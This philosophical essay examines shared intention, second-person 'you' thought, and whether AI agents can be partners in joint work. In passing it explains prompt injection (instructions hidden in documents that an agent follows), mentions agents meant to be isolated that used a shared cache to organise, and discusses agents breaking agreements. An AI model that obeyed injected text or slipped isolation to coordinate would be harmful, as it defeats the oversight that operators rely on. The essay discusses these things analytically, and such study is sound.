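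The agents' recorded reasoning is better evidence. In the original version of the main study, 381 agents with half a problem read another agent's entry. Only 21 of them ever referred to another worker, agent or process, and none of the 100 that ran on GPT-6 Astra did. In a further condition, the researchers put the missing numbers into the store themselves beforehand. All four models in this test found these numbers and used them as successfully as numbers from a partner, and the Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs now succeeded every time.

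A much larger case prompted the study. In July 2026, many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared software cache and used it to organise. When agents leave messages for each other, whether they intend to act together is a more open question than it is with four sets of notes. The small experiment at least shows that information can pass between agents, and make them succeed together, when apparently none of them has the others in mind.

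### What a better test would vary

Partners' success or failure therefore doesn't show whether they share an intention. GPT-6 Astra's agents got almost every joint answer right, though as far as anyone can tell they weren't trying to do anything jointly. The two Grok agents walked into a wall while doing a fair amount of what partners do, and business students missed gains that a pair of GPT-5 agents found. A shared intention also concerns what each partner would do if the other changed course or the task changed, so a test has to make such changes, preferably one at a time.

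With two agents writing the ten-page report and sharing a file for notes, the researchers could begin by varying what each agent is told about who will read the file. One group learns that a partner will read it, and another that nobody else will. If agents write the notes for a partner, the two groups' notes should differ. An agent writing only for itself can put "b = 4", but a partner would need something like "Budget: 4 pages, so you have 6". Abrahamsson and colleagues say that only a design of this kind could show whether agents write in order to be read.

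A second change would remove the partner's intention but keep its contribution. Suppose the budget agent learns halfway through that its partner has given up, but that six usable pages of results will still arrive from an old draft. If the agent only needed the pages, it has no reason to act differently, but if it meant to finish by way of its partner's intention, it has a reason to stop and find out what happened, even if it then decides to finish alone.

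The duty to inform the team is also a good test. Suppose only the budget agent, which has already finished its own four pages, sees that the funder has cut the limit to eight. Cohen and Levesque's definition implies that it should tell its partner, since their goal of a ten-page report has become impossible. For the test to be informative, sending the message should have some downside, and the instructions shouldn't tell agents to report changes. One ordinary half-sentence raised GPT-6 Astra's count from 1 run to 50, so an instruction of that sort could easily produce the whole effect.

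The abandoned agreements in *Talk is Cheap* need a different treatment, because there are at least three explanations for them. Researchers could remind the agent of the agreement immediately before it buys, and could separately give both agents one joint score, so that neither gains by cheating. The explanations predict different results:

| Why the agent broke the agreement | Effect of a reminder | Effect of a joint score |
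|---|---|---|
| It had stopped taking the agreement into account | large | small |
| It saw a better deal for itself | small | large |
| The two had agreed to different things | small | small |

Only the second row describes a partner who knew the plan and chose not to follow it. In the third, the right remedy is for both agents to restate the agreement before they act, which would also have helped the Grok pair. Running human pairs through the same conditions would be worthwhile, since people also forget, cheat and misunderstand each other, and we don't know how often they would in this game.

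An agent could pass most of these tests just by being helpful to everyone, as the seller was to the buyer. The tests should therefore also include an outsider. Suppose a third agent, with its own document, asks the budget agent for two of the ten pages. If the budget agent hands them over as readily as it would to its partner, the agreement with the partner has made no difference. If it refuses, or says it must ask first, it is treating those pages as already part of a plan, which requires keeping track of whom it made the plan with.

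## Whether a joint intention must refer to the partner as "you"

A researcher who knows her partner only as "whoever finance has put on the budget" may be able to meet all of Bratman's conditions for shared intention. Anyone who thinks she still lacks something has to explain what "you" would add. Defenders of the second person might mean the word "you", a way of thinking about the partner, or a relation between two people.

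The word itself is the least important part of referring to a partner as "you". Salje's *Thinking About You* (2017) describes two flatmates who have a code for tea. Three knocks on the bedroom wall are an offer, two mean yes and one means no. They can arrange to have tea together without saying "you" or anything else. Saying "you" isn't enough to address a partner either, since people say "there you are!" to their lost keys.

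The claim about thought is that partners must think of each other in a way that only "you" could express, much as Perry came to think of himself in a way that only "I" could express. The claim about address is that each partner must be able to address the other and be aware of being addressed. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. Christopher Peacocke agrees that people who call each other "you" are aware of each other in an elaborate way, but he thinks this awareness requires only first-person and third-person concepts. Conversely, a parent who looks at a sleeping child and thinks "I'm so proud of you" may be having a second-person thought, though the child can't notice anything. Even a good argument for either claim may apply only to conversation, and leave open what people need in order to act together.

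### Picking out a partner in any way that works

On Ludwig's account, partners share an intention when each intends to bring it about that they do something according to a plan they share when they act. To intend this, a person needs some way of picking out the others, and in his chapter in Fiebich's *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (2020), Ludwig says that a description is enough. The organiser of a flash mob might give people different roles without telling anyone about the others' roles. Each participant has to know their own part and that somebody is arranging the rest, but doesn't need to know who the others are.

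Gilbert rejects much of what Bratman and Ludwig say about personal intentions, but in *Shared intention and personal intentions* she too allows that a statement about what "we" intend may refer to the parties either as particular individuals or as people with certain general features. "We residents intend to keep the pond clean" would be an example of the latter. She then concentrates on particular individuals for simplicity.

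Another argument, which Eilan reconstructs from Heck's denial that second-person thought exists, is that such thought would be redundant. Someone who sees Sally trailing sugar can already think about her before he decides to speak to her, so it's hard to see what a new way of thinking about her would contribute.

Thinking of himself as "I" changed what Perry did, and we can test whether "you" makes a similar difference. Suppose a mutual friend tells the researcher that her colleague will do the budget if she does the results, and tells the colleague the same about her. She looks across the office and thinks "that man will do it if I do". They might well both start work. If they then talk, and each thinks of the other as "you", they can also ask questions, object and make proposals. But talking gives each of them new information, for example that the other is listening, and this information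 alone may explain the difference. So "you" doesn't seem to be essential in the way that "I" was for Perry, or at least what the partners do doesn't show that it is.

### What the second person might add

Salje starts from the conditions under which it's appropriate to call someone "you" and not "that person". Suppose two people at a party are interested in each other but shy. Each watches the other from the corner of an eye while pretending to listen to somebody else. Neither knows that the other is watching, and as far as either can tell, "that person" is still the appropriate way to refer to the other.

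In Shakespeare's *The Winter's Tale*, Hermione stands still and lets her husband Leontes take her for a statue. He remarks that the real Hermione had fewer wrinkles. She knows that he is looking at her, but he doesn't know that she is looking back. Salje imagines her muttering that he's one to talk, since he gave her the wrinkles. At this stage "he's one to talk" and "you're one to talk" would do almost equally well. Then she winks at him, and according to Salje only "you" will now do. All four of these conditions finally hold:

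1. Hermione is aware of Leontes.
2. Leontes is aware of Hermione.
3. Hermione is aware that Leontes is aware of her.
4. Leontes is aware that Hermione is aware of him.

The shy pair meet only the first two conditions, and Hermione before the wink meets the first three. Following Peacocke, Salje calls the full set "interpersonal self-consciousness".

This might still be a fact about speech. Even after the wink, Hermione could turn to her friend Paulina and say "he's one to talk". The remark would be pointed, but Paulina would understand it, and it would express much the same complaint. The wink seems to settle how Hermione should speak *to Leontes*, which is roughly what Heck would have predicted.

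Salje's case for a special kind of thought depends on a dilemma for Peacocke. He could say that the thought behind "you look nice" is just "that person looks nice", but then the awareness that goes with "you" would belong to language alone. Or he could put the awareness into the thought, so that the speaker thinks of the other as the person she is conscious of as being conscious of her being conscious of them. Children use "you" by the age of three, and it's very unlikely that they think anything of the kind. Salje proposes instead that the four conditions make a simple thought available. A person has to perceive a cup to think "that is chipped", but the thought is about the cup, not about perceiving it. Similarly, the child has to be in contact with someone to think "you", but needn't be able to describe the contact.

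The comparison with perception persuasively answers the worry about children. But Peacocke could also attribute two simple things to the child, the thought "that person looks nice" and a separate sense that the person is paying attention to her. Salje might reply that this leaves out the typical effects of a "you"-thought, mainly coordinated action such as waving back or starting a conversation. It isn't obvious why the two together couldn't have those effects. And although "you"-thoughts lead to coordinated action, it doesn't follow that coordinated action needs them.

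Salje's account of address is more useful for joint action. To address someone is to act with the intention that they notice one's attention to them, partly by recognising that very intention. Suppose two guests at a conference dinner talk loudly about the work of a famous speaker a few seats away and glance at her admiringly, hoping she will notice. They aren't addressing her, because they don't want her to recognise that intention. Someone who squeezes a friend's hand on a railway platform does address them, without speaking. Verbal address would clearly be too strict a condition on acting together, but this definition doesn't require address to be verbal.

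Sebastian Rödl, a German philosopher, and the Warwick philosopher Guy Longworth also defend the second person, but Salje counts them as opponents because they don't think that "you"-thoughts are separate from "I"-thoughts. When someone tells the researcher "you are about to miss your train", she understands only if she thinks "*I* am about to miss my train". Longworth explains this by saying that she and the speaker share a single thought, which each grasps in a different way. On his view, second-person thinking is a way of sharing another person's first-person thoughts.

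Rödl contrasts predicates that apply to one subject with predicates that relate two, or action with transaction. His example, as Eilan reports it, is giving someone an apple. This doesn't divide into one person holding out an apple and another taking it, because each acts *towards* the other. Rödl says that the second person makes the "I" itself a relation and "does not add a You to an I".

Giving and receiving do seem to need both people in this way, but it's less clear that painting a house does. Two painters may never hand each other anything, and each could describe the whole job without mentioning a giver or a receiver. If Rödl is right, joint actions need "I–you" thinking wherever they contain transactions, such as the colleague handing the researcher his accounts or promising them by Wednesday. To extend this to every joint action, he would have to show that each one contains a transaction.

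Eilan's examples include "Jack saw Jill", "Jack and Jill watched a film together" and "Jack promised Jill that he would come". A promise needs a response from Jill that differs from what Jack does and depends on it, and Eilan uses this two-sided structure to explain what a second-person relation is. Watching a film together is the joint action, but it isn't her example of that structure, because the predicate simply applies to both of them. Anyone who thinks joint intention requires a second-person relation therefore needs an argument that Jack and Jill couldn't watch the film *together* unless they also stood in a relation like the one that promising involves.

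It could be argued that people have to be in touch before they can share anything, but they can be in touch without sharing an intention. In the handout *Joint Attention and the Second Person*, Eilan describes a university meeting at which administrators praise the institution's "entrepreneurial gene" and you meet a colleague's eyes. In one version, a deadpan glance is enough to establish that you both think the same of it. In another, you expect shared despair and find enthusiasm. Eilan holds that people who attend to something together are aware of each other as "you", and that this requires a readiness to communicate. But you and the enthusiastic colleague are in touch too, and you disagree completely. Addressing each other gives people a way to find out whether they have an intention in common.

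The introduction to a special issue of the journal *Inquiry*, *The point of view of shared agency* (2023), makes a more direct link. A man joining a queue sees that the others are queuing, knows that he is too, and concludes "we are queuing". Another man is pushing a car with friends, and when a passer-by asks, he says "we are pushing the car to the petrol station". He doesn't seem to infer this from observing the others and knowing what he himself is doing. Johannes Roessler's paper in the issue argues that such knowledge depends on communication, and that in a sense its basic form is "I am doing *x* with you". This fits the car example well. But Roessler restricts the claim to joint activities in which participants have this kind of knowledge, and some people who act together may have to rely on observation and trust.

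Heal comes closest to tying second-person thought to joint action itself. She thinks co-operation is the natural setting for such thought. When people openly co-operate, they intend and judge as "we", and each has a way of thinking of the other that supplies a reason to contribute. Her slogan is that "you" is "we minus I". If the researcher thinks "we need ten pages" and subtracts her own six, what is left is the part of their task that falls to the man in finance, not just a fact about him.

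But the slogan explains "you" in terms of "we", so it gives no reason to think that partners need "you" before they can intend something as "we". According to Eilan's summary, Heal also holds that some co-operative reasoning needs only a "we-minus-I" way of thinking, one step short of full "you"-thinking, and that only face-to-face co-operation provides the basis for the last step. If so, even Heal, who is sympathetic to the second-person view, accepts that some co-operation does not require full "you"-thinking.

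### Starting from "we"

Other philosophers think that "we" is basic and that nothing simpler can replace it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate accept some version of both the claim that collective attitudes are irreducible and the claim that only individuals have attitudes, and try to reconcile the two.

Searle argues that a "we-intention" can't be reduced to individual intentions plus mutual beliefs. His example is a business school whose students learn Adam Smith's doctrine of the hidden hand. Each graduate comes to believe that he will help humanity most by pursuing his own selfish interests, intends to help in this way, and believes that the others believe and intend the same. In one version, the graduates go off and pursue their own interests. In another, they first meet on graduation day and make a pact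 to help humanity together by each doing so. In both versions they have the same goal and know about each other, and their behaviour afterwards may be identical, but Searle finds a collective intention only where there is a pact.

The example shows that a common goal and common knowledge aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out a better analysis. Graduates without a pact may *expect* the others to pursue their own interests, but none of them needs to intend that they help humanity by way of one another's intentions, which Bratman would require. They also have no common plan of the kind Ludwig requires. Searle creates the contrasting case by having the graduates get together and make a pact. A defender of the second person could say that the pact matters because the graduates address each other. Searle would presumably answer that it matters because it leaves a we-intention in each of them,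 however it produces one.

*Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig 2007) describes two constraints that Searle places on any account of we-intentions. First, all consciousness is in individual minds, so there are no group minds. Second, what a person has in mind can't depend on whether that person is radically mistaken about what is going on. Searle accepts that even a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine, could therefore have a we-intention. So he can't require that anyone be there for the thinker to address.

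This seems to conflict directly with Eilan's version of the second-person view, on which only a "simulacrum" of "you"-thinking remains if we take away the other person and her thoughts. Ingvar Johansson similarly objects to Searle that people can frame a single intention jointly only if direct realism is true, roughly the view that we are in contact with the world itself and not with a picture of it in the brain. But *having* a we-intention is different from *sharing* one. The passer-by who helped to push a "stalled" car, while its driver was only stretching his calves, had a thought about "we" but shared it with nobody. A brain in a vat would always be in that position. Searle may therefore be right about what a lone thinker can have in mind, even if sharing an intention requires a real partner in some real relation to the thinker.

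Ludwig's chapter in Fiebich's volume adds a grammatical objection to accounts that treat we-intentions as a distinct kind of intending, among which Ludwig includes Searle's. If "intend" meant one thing for joint action and another for individual action, "They intend to build a boat together and sail it individually" should sound odd, as "he left the room and his hat" does. It sounds normal, so the difference more plausibly lies in *what* people intend. The grammar of one verb may not settle much about psychology, but Searle still has to explain why the sentence sounds normal to English speakers.

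Hans Bernhard Schmid defends a "we" that is even less like a list of partners. He starts from how people know their own intentions. Someone who thinks "I intend to go" doesn't first pick out a person and then check that this person is herself. Schmid holds that "we intend to go" can work similarly. People who act together spontaneously don't check who is there before they have a sense of "us". By a plural subject he means this shared self-awareness, and he denies that it involves an extra being besides the individuals.

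If "we" doesn't pick anyone out, it can't pick the partner out as "you", so the requirement would rest on a mistake. But Schmid himself mentions someone who starts to co-operate with what turns out to be a shop-window dummy, and no one makes that kind of mistake about "I". He suggests in reply that a real "we"-thought has a different form, because it exists only between people. He also suggests that "I"-thoughts can be mistaken, as when an academic forgets that a colleague is co-writing a paper and comes to think of it as *his* project. The academic is wrong about whose project it is, but not about who *he* is. The man with the dummy is wrong about who is with him, so his "we" seems to have been directed at something, and partners still need some way of directing it at each other.

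### "I will if you will"

Velleman looks for one intention that several people literally hold together, rather than separate intentions that match. When a dean asks what the philosophy department intends to do about a vacancy, she isn't asking for seventeen intentions that happen to agree, and none of the department's seventeen members can settle the matter alone.

Velleman combines an idea of Gilbert's with one of Searle's. Gilbert once suggested, though she has since given this up, that people pool their wills when each expresses a conditional commitment, on the understanding that nobody is committed until everyone has done the same. Searle's idea is that an intention represents something as happening because of that very representation. Velleman argues that spoken words, like mental states, can do this. Suppose one person says "I'll lift my end of the sofa if you'll lift yours", and the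 other says the same. The two statements settle that the sofa will move only when taken together, so they make up a single decision that belongs to both speakers.

"You" is prominent in this exchange, but the commitments can be stated without it. Let $r$ mean that the researcher writes the results and $b$ that her colleague writes the budget. If each promised only to act if the other acts, they would have

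$$b \rightarrow r \quad\text{and}\quad r \rightarrow b,$$

and both formulas are true if nobody does anything. Gilbert's version depends on what people have *expressed*. Let $E_r$ and $E_b$ mean that the researcher and the colleague have each expressed this kind of commitment. Then

$$(E_r \wedge E_b) \rightarrow r \quad\text{and}\quad (E_r \wedge E_b) \rightarrow b.$$

Once both have spoken, $E_r \wedge E_b$ is true, and $r$ and $b$ follow. Names or job titles can fill all the places in these formulas. Fifty households could exchange commitments of this form in the third person by signing a sheet that says "each of the undersigned will pay £100 towards a playground if all fifty households sign".

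The formulas don't specify what counts as expressing a commitment, and that may still depend on address. If the researcher and her colleague each wrote "I will if the other will" in a private diary, they wouldn't have exchanged anything, because neither one's words would have reached the other. But they needn't address each other directly. The head of department could take a conditional offer from each of them in private and then tell them that both have agreed. They would be as settled on the report as if they had spoken to each other, even though each had addressed only the head as "you" and had not yet said or thought "you" about the other.

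### Four awkward partnerships

Suppose the researcher rings finance to ask for Daniel, but Tom picks up, and because the line is bad she takes him for Daniel. She explains the report, and he agrees to do the budget. If her intention were about Daniel, because she thinks of her partner under that name, she would share it with nobody, since Daniel has never heard of the report. It's more natural to say that she shares it with Tom, who is writing the budget because of what she said to him. Salje's rule that a second-person thought refers to its addressee gives this result, but so would thinking of him as "the man on the phone". So partners need to refer to the person they are dealing with, whatever else they believe about him, but they don't need a special second-person kind of thought to do so.

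A mistake can also leave a second-person thought without a partner. In one of Salje's cases, a student thinks a classmate is smiling at her, but the classmate is smiling at someone behind her. Salje allows that if the student smiles back, she really is addressing the classmate and thinking of her as "you", though in a secondary way, because the attempt to make contact fails. If the student also thinks "we're going to laugh about this later", that is so far only her own plan.

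Partners can seem to act together even when they know each other only by description. Suppose an organiser asks two volunteers to hang a banner across a wide bridge. Each is to bring half of it to one end at six, and each knows only that "someone else" will bring the other half for the same purpose. They both turn up and hang the banner. Each intends that the two of them hang it by way of the other's intention, and it seems right to say that they did it together. The volunteers know what their joint effort is for, whereas the members of a spy network that Fiebich mentions in summarising Katherine Ritchie's chapter may not. Ritchie thinks that the spies still co-operate in a minimal sense, through their roles, but she doesn't require a shared intention for that. Defenders of address can point out that the organiser spoke to both volunteers, but this relates each volunteer to the organiser,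 not to the other volunteer.

If a lamp post is in the way, though, one of them has to shout "can you move left?" She still knows the other only as "someone else", because she doesn't know his name and can't see his face. But people can address someone they know only by description, as in a letter that begins "Dear Sir or Madam", so the volunteers can start to say "you" as soon as they need to.

Suppose two editors on different continents compile a dictionary by letters that take three months to arrive. There may be no moment at which each is aware of the other's attention, so the editors may never meet Salje's four conditions if all four have to hold at the same time. But each writer addresses his reader by Salje's definition, because he intends the reader to notice eventually that the letter is for him. Salje also leaves open whether people can address each other without perceiving each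 other, and gives the example of two people who mean to think of each other at midnight.

The editors share an intention even when both are asleep, so sharing one can't require mutual attention, though it might require a readiness to answer. If one of them dies in March and the other, who hasn't heard, writes to him in April, her thinking hasn't changed since February. She still intends that they finish the dictionary, but she no longer shares that intention with him, because he isn't there to share it. Eilan's emphasis on the real other person therefore seems right about sharing, even if one doubts that the April letter contains only an imitation of second-person thought.

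The hardest case for the requirement is a crowd. Ludwig discusses an example of Cédric Paternotte's in which a hundred people want to demonstrate against racial inequality. None of them knows beforehand whether the others will come, but they all do, and they demonstrate together. If each of $n$ people had to think of every other as "you", they would need

$$n(n-1)$$

such thoughts between them. Two people need 2, a hundred need 9,900, and a march of ten thousand needs almost a hundred million. For Ludwig it's enough that each thinks of the group as the people who are there to demonstrate.

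A marcher could address the whole crowd as "you", as a speaker on a platform usually does. But a marcher at the back who joins in a chant doesn't expect each of the others to notice *her*, so her "you" would mean no more than "everyone who is marching".

The remaining option is to deny that the crowd shares an intention. Bratman limits his account to small groups without a leader, which includes a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. But he sets larger cases aside without saying that people in them fail to act together. The demonstrators also differ from people who all run to the same shelter in the rain, since each of them wants the gathering to be a demonstration and is counting on others to make it one. Excluding them only because they can't all address each other would be odd, unless we had already accepted that a joint intention must refer to the partner as "you".

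### Partners who still have things to settle

The crowd example shows that not all joint action requires an intention that refers to the partner as "you". The example of the volunteers on the bridge shows that even small-scale joint action doesn't require this, since there are only two of them. The volunteers are a marginal case, because two people who act together usually know each other and talk, but this supports only the weaker claim that partners usually set up a shared intention by addressing each other. An organiser or a signed sheet can set one up instead.

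A relation of address is not a strict condition on shared intention, but small-scale partners do need one when they work out their subplans between themselves. The volunteers needed no contact as long as somebody else had settled the plan and nothing went wrong, but many partners have to settle it themselves. On Bratman's account, one job of a shared intention is to provide a framework for bargaining, and a proposal must be made to someone who can take it as meant for them and accept it or turn it down. A go-between can carry the messages, but the researcher must still be able to direct her proposal at whoever is writing the budget, and that person must be able to answer it as hers.

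This requirement follows partly from what bargaining is, but it still limits which pairs can do this sort of thing together. The partners don't have to use the word "you". They also don't need a distinctive kind of thought, unless Salje can show that "that person" plus a sense of the person's attention isn't enough. Nor does "you" have to appear in what each partner intends. When the researcher drafts her results, she can intend that she and "whoever finance has put on the budget" finish by Friday. But when she finds that she needs another page, she has to ask that person for it.

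## Whether an AI system can think of a partner as "you"

On Tuesday the researcher finds that her results need a seventh page. In version B she types "can you get the budget down to three?", and the AI agent replies "I can, if you take the travel costs into your section." If they are to settle this between themselves, her question has to reach whatever is writing the budget, and the counter-offer has to be about her. Between two colleagues in an office this would normally need no explanation, but with the agent both uses of "you" need explaining.

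### How a chat marks its speakers

A language model continues text, so software has to turn a conversation into a text for it to continue. In an article for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Derek Shiller describes how software usually does this, by laying the conversation out like the script of a play. The script opens with the developer's instructions, or "system prompt", which may begin with a sentence such as "You are ChatGPT". The speeches follow, separated by markers and labelled "user" for the person and "assistant" or something similar for the model. On its turn, the model writes the speech under the assistant's label, and the software shows it to the person as a reply.

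The model processes the markers and labels like any other words. It could also write the user's next message. Shiller points out that the labels could just as well be "Spiderman" and "The Pirate Queen". Developers can also put messages the model never wrote under the assistant's label.

In such a script, "you" in the assistant's lines normally addresses the user's part. It refers to the researcher because software puts what she types under the user's label and sends the reply to her screen. If a student wrote both parts as an exercise, "you" would still address the user's part, but it wouldn't refer to a real person.

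### Inheriting a name and inheriting "you"

One argument that a language model's words refer to things is based on how names work. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, people can refer to Cicero even if all they know is that he was a Roman orator, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers going back to whoever first gave it to him. Each speaker who picks up the name has to intend to use it for the same person. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that their "Cicero" still refers to Cicero because their design plays the role that this intention plays for people. Developers build them to go on using words as the training texts use them, and a model can't make "Cicero" its name for something else.

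*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training doesn't treat those texts as being about anyone. It uses them only as data on which words follow which, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering what the books mean. Koch in effect answers this objection in his reply to another critic, Mitchell Green. His claim is about what developers built the models to do, and he allows that the models do it by quite different means from people. This seems a fair answer, and the two sides are closer than they sound, since *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also grounds meaning in what the designers intended.

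But Koch argues only for names and for words that stand for kinds of things. If $c$ is an occasion on which someone speaks, the difference from "you" is roughly this:

$$\mathrm{ref}(\text{Cicero}, c) = \text{Cicero}, \qquad \mathrm{ref}(\text{you}, c) = \text{whoever the speaker addresses in } c.$$

The name refers to the same man on every occasion, while "you" refers to whoever is being addressed. A model could inherit that rule from human use, just as it could inherit the name, but it can't inherit whom "you" refers to on a particular occasion. The many uses of "you" in its training texts were directed at customers, readers of manuals and characters in films, not at this researcher on this Tuesday.

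The context has to determine whom "you" refers to, and that may not take much. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the narrator shares an email account with his son, and both are called Samuel. Their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", offering him a chance to shop for a car. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name refers to whichever of them filled in the form. The "you" in the same message presumably does too. So software can use "you" to refer to a particular person without anyone thinking about that person. The agent's "you" refers to the researcher at least as well as the bank's refers to Samuel.

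It would be odd to say that the bank's program *thinks* of Samuel as "you", since it would send the same words whatever he did. What the agent does looks more like keeping track of someone, because its next sentence depends on what the researcher has just written. If she says that six pages will do after all, it can reply "then you have six and I can keep four". But suppose she goes to lunch, and the head of department sits down at her keyboard and asks what they have so far. The agent may well tell him "you've offered to take the travel costs", whereas the colleague on the telephone would probably notice a new voice. The agent has kept track of a label, which amounts to keeping track of a person only while the same person is using it.

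### Telling one's own words from a partner's

To answer a proposal, a partner also has to know which proposals were its own. Shiller argues that a language model processes the text it receives in the same way as the text it produces, so the processing doesn't distinguish between them. If someone inserts "I'll do it in three pages" under the assistant's label, the agent will probably carry on as if it had said so. But the colleague might protest, if shown forged minutes of a meeting, that he never said what they recorded. Shiller concludes that it isn't obvious why a model should identify with one side of the conversation more than the other.

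This conclusion seems too strong. People read their own diaries and their friends' letters with the same eyes, but the name at the top still affects what they do next. The labels are part of what the model reads, so it can respond differently to the two parts. Shiller also allows that later training may encourage some identification with the assistant. The forged line shows only that the model has little besides the label to distinguish the two parts.

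In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) surveys the research and reports that models can partly recognise text they wrote earlier, though the results depend on how researchers phrase the prompt. Models that developers have trained to behave in a certain way can also describe that behaviour when asked. But recognising one's own style would help least when two copies of one model write a report together, which is where joint work most needs it. The copies write in the same style, so an agent that relied on style would take its partner's pages for its own. In the experiment with the shared store of numbers, agents that read another agent's entry hardly ever mentioned another worker. Nobody had told them there was one, so this wasn't exactly a mistake, but it suggests that they don't often consider where text came from.

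*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a test in the other direction. One model chats with another for several turns and, after each turn, guesses which model its partner is. It isn't allowed to ask, so it has to rely on clues in the partner's tone, knowledge and recurring phrases. This tests whether a model can recognise a *kind* of partner, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it can keep track of one particular partner. Similarly, a person can hear that a caller is Welsh without knowing who he is, and can talk to him perfectly well without placing the accent.

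Keeping several people apart is harder, because the label "user" no longer identifies a single person. Suppose the researcher, the colleague from finance and the agent are all in one chat, with each person's name in front of their messages. Just after the agent has spoken, the researcher writes "can you send the accounts?" She means the colleague, the only one who has them. The agent will answer out of turn if it takes every "you" to mean itself, or to mean whoever spoke last. Simple rules like these would get many messages right, so a good test should count only the messages on which they fail.

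Text that the user passes on raises a similar problem. The researcher might paste in an email in which the funder asks her, "could you drop the travel table?" If the agent deletes the table without checking with her, it has treated the funder's "you" as referring to itself. In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately causes this kind of mistake by hiding instructions in a document or web page, which an agent then reads and follows. Security researchers treat this as a security problem, but it's also a failure to work out whom a sentence addresses.

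### Being the one who was asked

Perry followed the trail of sugar until he realised that *he* was the shopper with the torn sack. A model may be able to predict what "the assistant" will say without realising that it is the assistant. Shiller recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text about an imaginary model called Pangolin, which answers in German. When they asked it questions in English, in a script that labelled the next speaker "Pangolin", the model answered in German. Shiller thinks it was only predicting what would follow the label. He compares it to someone whose job is to guess how scripts continue. If she reads "You are the Pirate Queen", she learns what sort of speech to expect but nothing about herself.

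The comparison is helpful, but it relies on her having a life outside the script, as Shiller partly concedes in saying the analogy isn't entirely apt. She already knows who she is, so she can tell that the sentence isn't about her. It's much less clear what a model would contrast the assistant with. The assistant's speeches in version B also have effects outside the conversation. When the agent writes a request to cut a table from the budget, software cuts it. An agent that replies "I can" and then changes the file has at least behaved as if the question were for it to answer.

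A model's description of itself can change quite easily. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives sample answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024. After the instruction "You are a researcher", it described itself as a researcher with no personal experiences or emotions. When playing an engineer, it described itself as a language model but added, "I'm also an engineer". When the experimenters pushed its internal activity away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. These are selected answers from an older model, so they don't show how often this happens.

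A partner doesn't seem to need to know what sort of thing it is to address someone, so such answers needn't be alarming. A man who believes he is Napoleon can still ask his doctor "what do you want?" and mean the doctor, because he knows that he is the one asking and that the doctor is the one he asked. An agent that mistakenly calls itself an engineer could also know that it is the one asking and whom it is addressing.

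A partner also probably doesn't need much introspection. In the most direct experiment in Fenoglio's survey, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether this affected what the model reported about its own state. He found limited introspective awareness that was highly unreliable and varied with the context. But small children who already say "you" can't report much about their inner states either. Poor introspection matters more when the researcher asks the agent *why* it did something.

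### What the researcher is talking to

The opposite question is whether the researcher can think of the agent as "you". On a bad telephone line, she could share an intention with Tom even if she mistook him for Daniel, because she was referring to the person she was dealing with. She may likewise be able to say "you" to the agent without a theory of what it is. But something must be there to take up what she says, and it must last longer than one reply if they are to finish a report together.

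In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had that belief, whether or not it has a mind. By that standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the flat, so Chalmers identifies what the researcher is talking to but leaves open whether it thinks.

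Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain how he arrives at it. Whatever we talk to should actually process our words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system whose apparent beliefs and desires are reasonably coherent and match the ones we ascribe to it. The model meets these criteria poorly, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves quite differently in different ones. For example, while the researcher's agent agrees to three pages, the same model may be telling someone else that budgets should never be shorter than ten.

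The hardware is no better a candidate for the AI partner in a conversation, because successive messages may go to computers in New York, Texas and California, each of which is serving many other people at the same time. Shiller compares the service to an agency of identical writers, where a different writer may pick up each line of a script and will work on other scripts in between.

The remaining candidate is the instance, usually called a *virtual instance*, whatever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* defends the reality of such things with an example from Chalmers. An online shop's basket may exist on several computers around the world, but there really is a basket, and customers can put things in it and take them out. Because a service may switch between models in the middle of a conversation, Chalmers himself identifies the partner with a *thread*, a series of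 instances in which each one receives the conversation so far from the one before.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on consciousness, thinks the persisting partner in a chatbot conversation is an illusion. He compares the conversation to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. One doctor says this doesn't matter because he now writes a full transcript of every appointment, so the next doctor will count as the same person. He is obviously wrong, and according to Birch, only a transcript and similar weights connect a chatbot's replies.

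Beckmann and Butlin answer that the connections inside the model are much richer than that. As the model reads each small piece of text, it computes a "key", which indicates what kind of information is there, and a "value", which carries the information. At later pieces, the model compares its current needs with the earlier keys and draws on the values that match. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B is on its 101st piece of text, it draws on

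$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

such links to earlier positions (8 for each of 80 layers and 100 positions), each of which carries 128 numbers.

The figure is impressive, but it doesn't refute Birch by itself, because the keys and values all follow from the transcript and the weights. That is why a server can discard them after a reply and recompute them when the next message arrives. A better answer is that a transcript and fixed weights determine far more about a language model than notes determine about a doctor. As *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out, a fair comparison would give each new doctor the same brain and lifetime of experience as the last one. Birch also stresses that chance affects each word the model writes. But someone who draws lots between a pizza and a walk doesn't become a different person just because the lots could have gone the other way.

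If the weights matter this much, Chalmers has a problem too. Beckmann and Butlin argue that when a service switches models, the conversation passes to a new partner, even though the transcript continues. A colleague who inherits his predecessor's emails can carry on with the report, but he would say "my predecessor agreed to that", not "I agreed to that".

Threads can also split. Suppose the researcher copies Monday's conversation into a second window and continues both. In one window she persuades the agent to agree to three pages, and in the other it insists on five. Both threads continue Monday's conversation, so each agent can say "as I agreed yesterday" with equal right. Chalmers can say that there are now two threads with a common beginning. That's consistent, but it means that she has gained a partner by copying a file, and that "the one I agreed with on Monday" no longer refers to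 only one of them.

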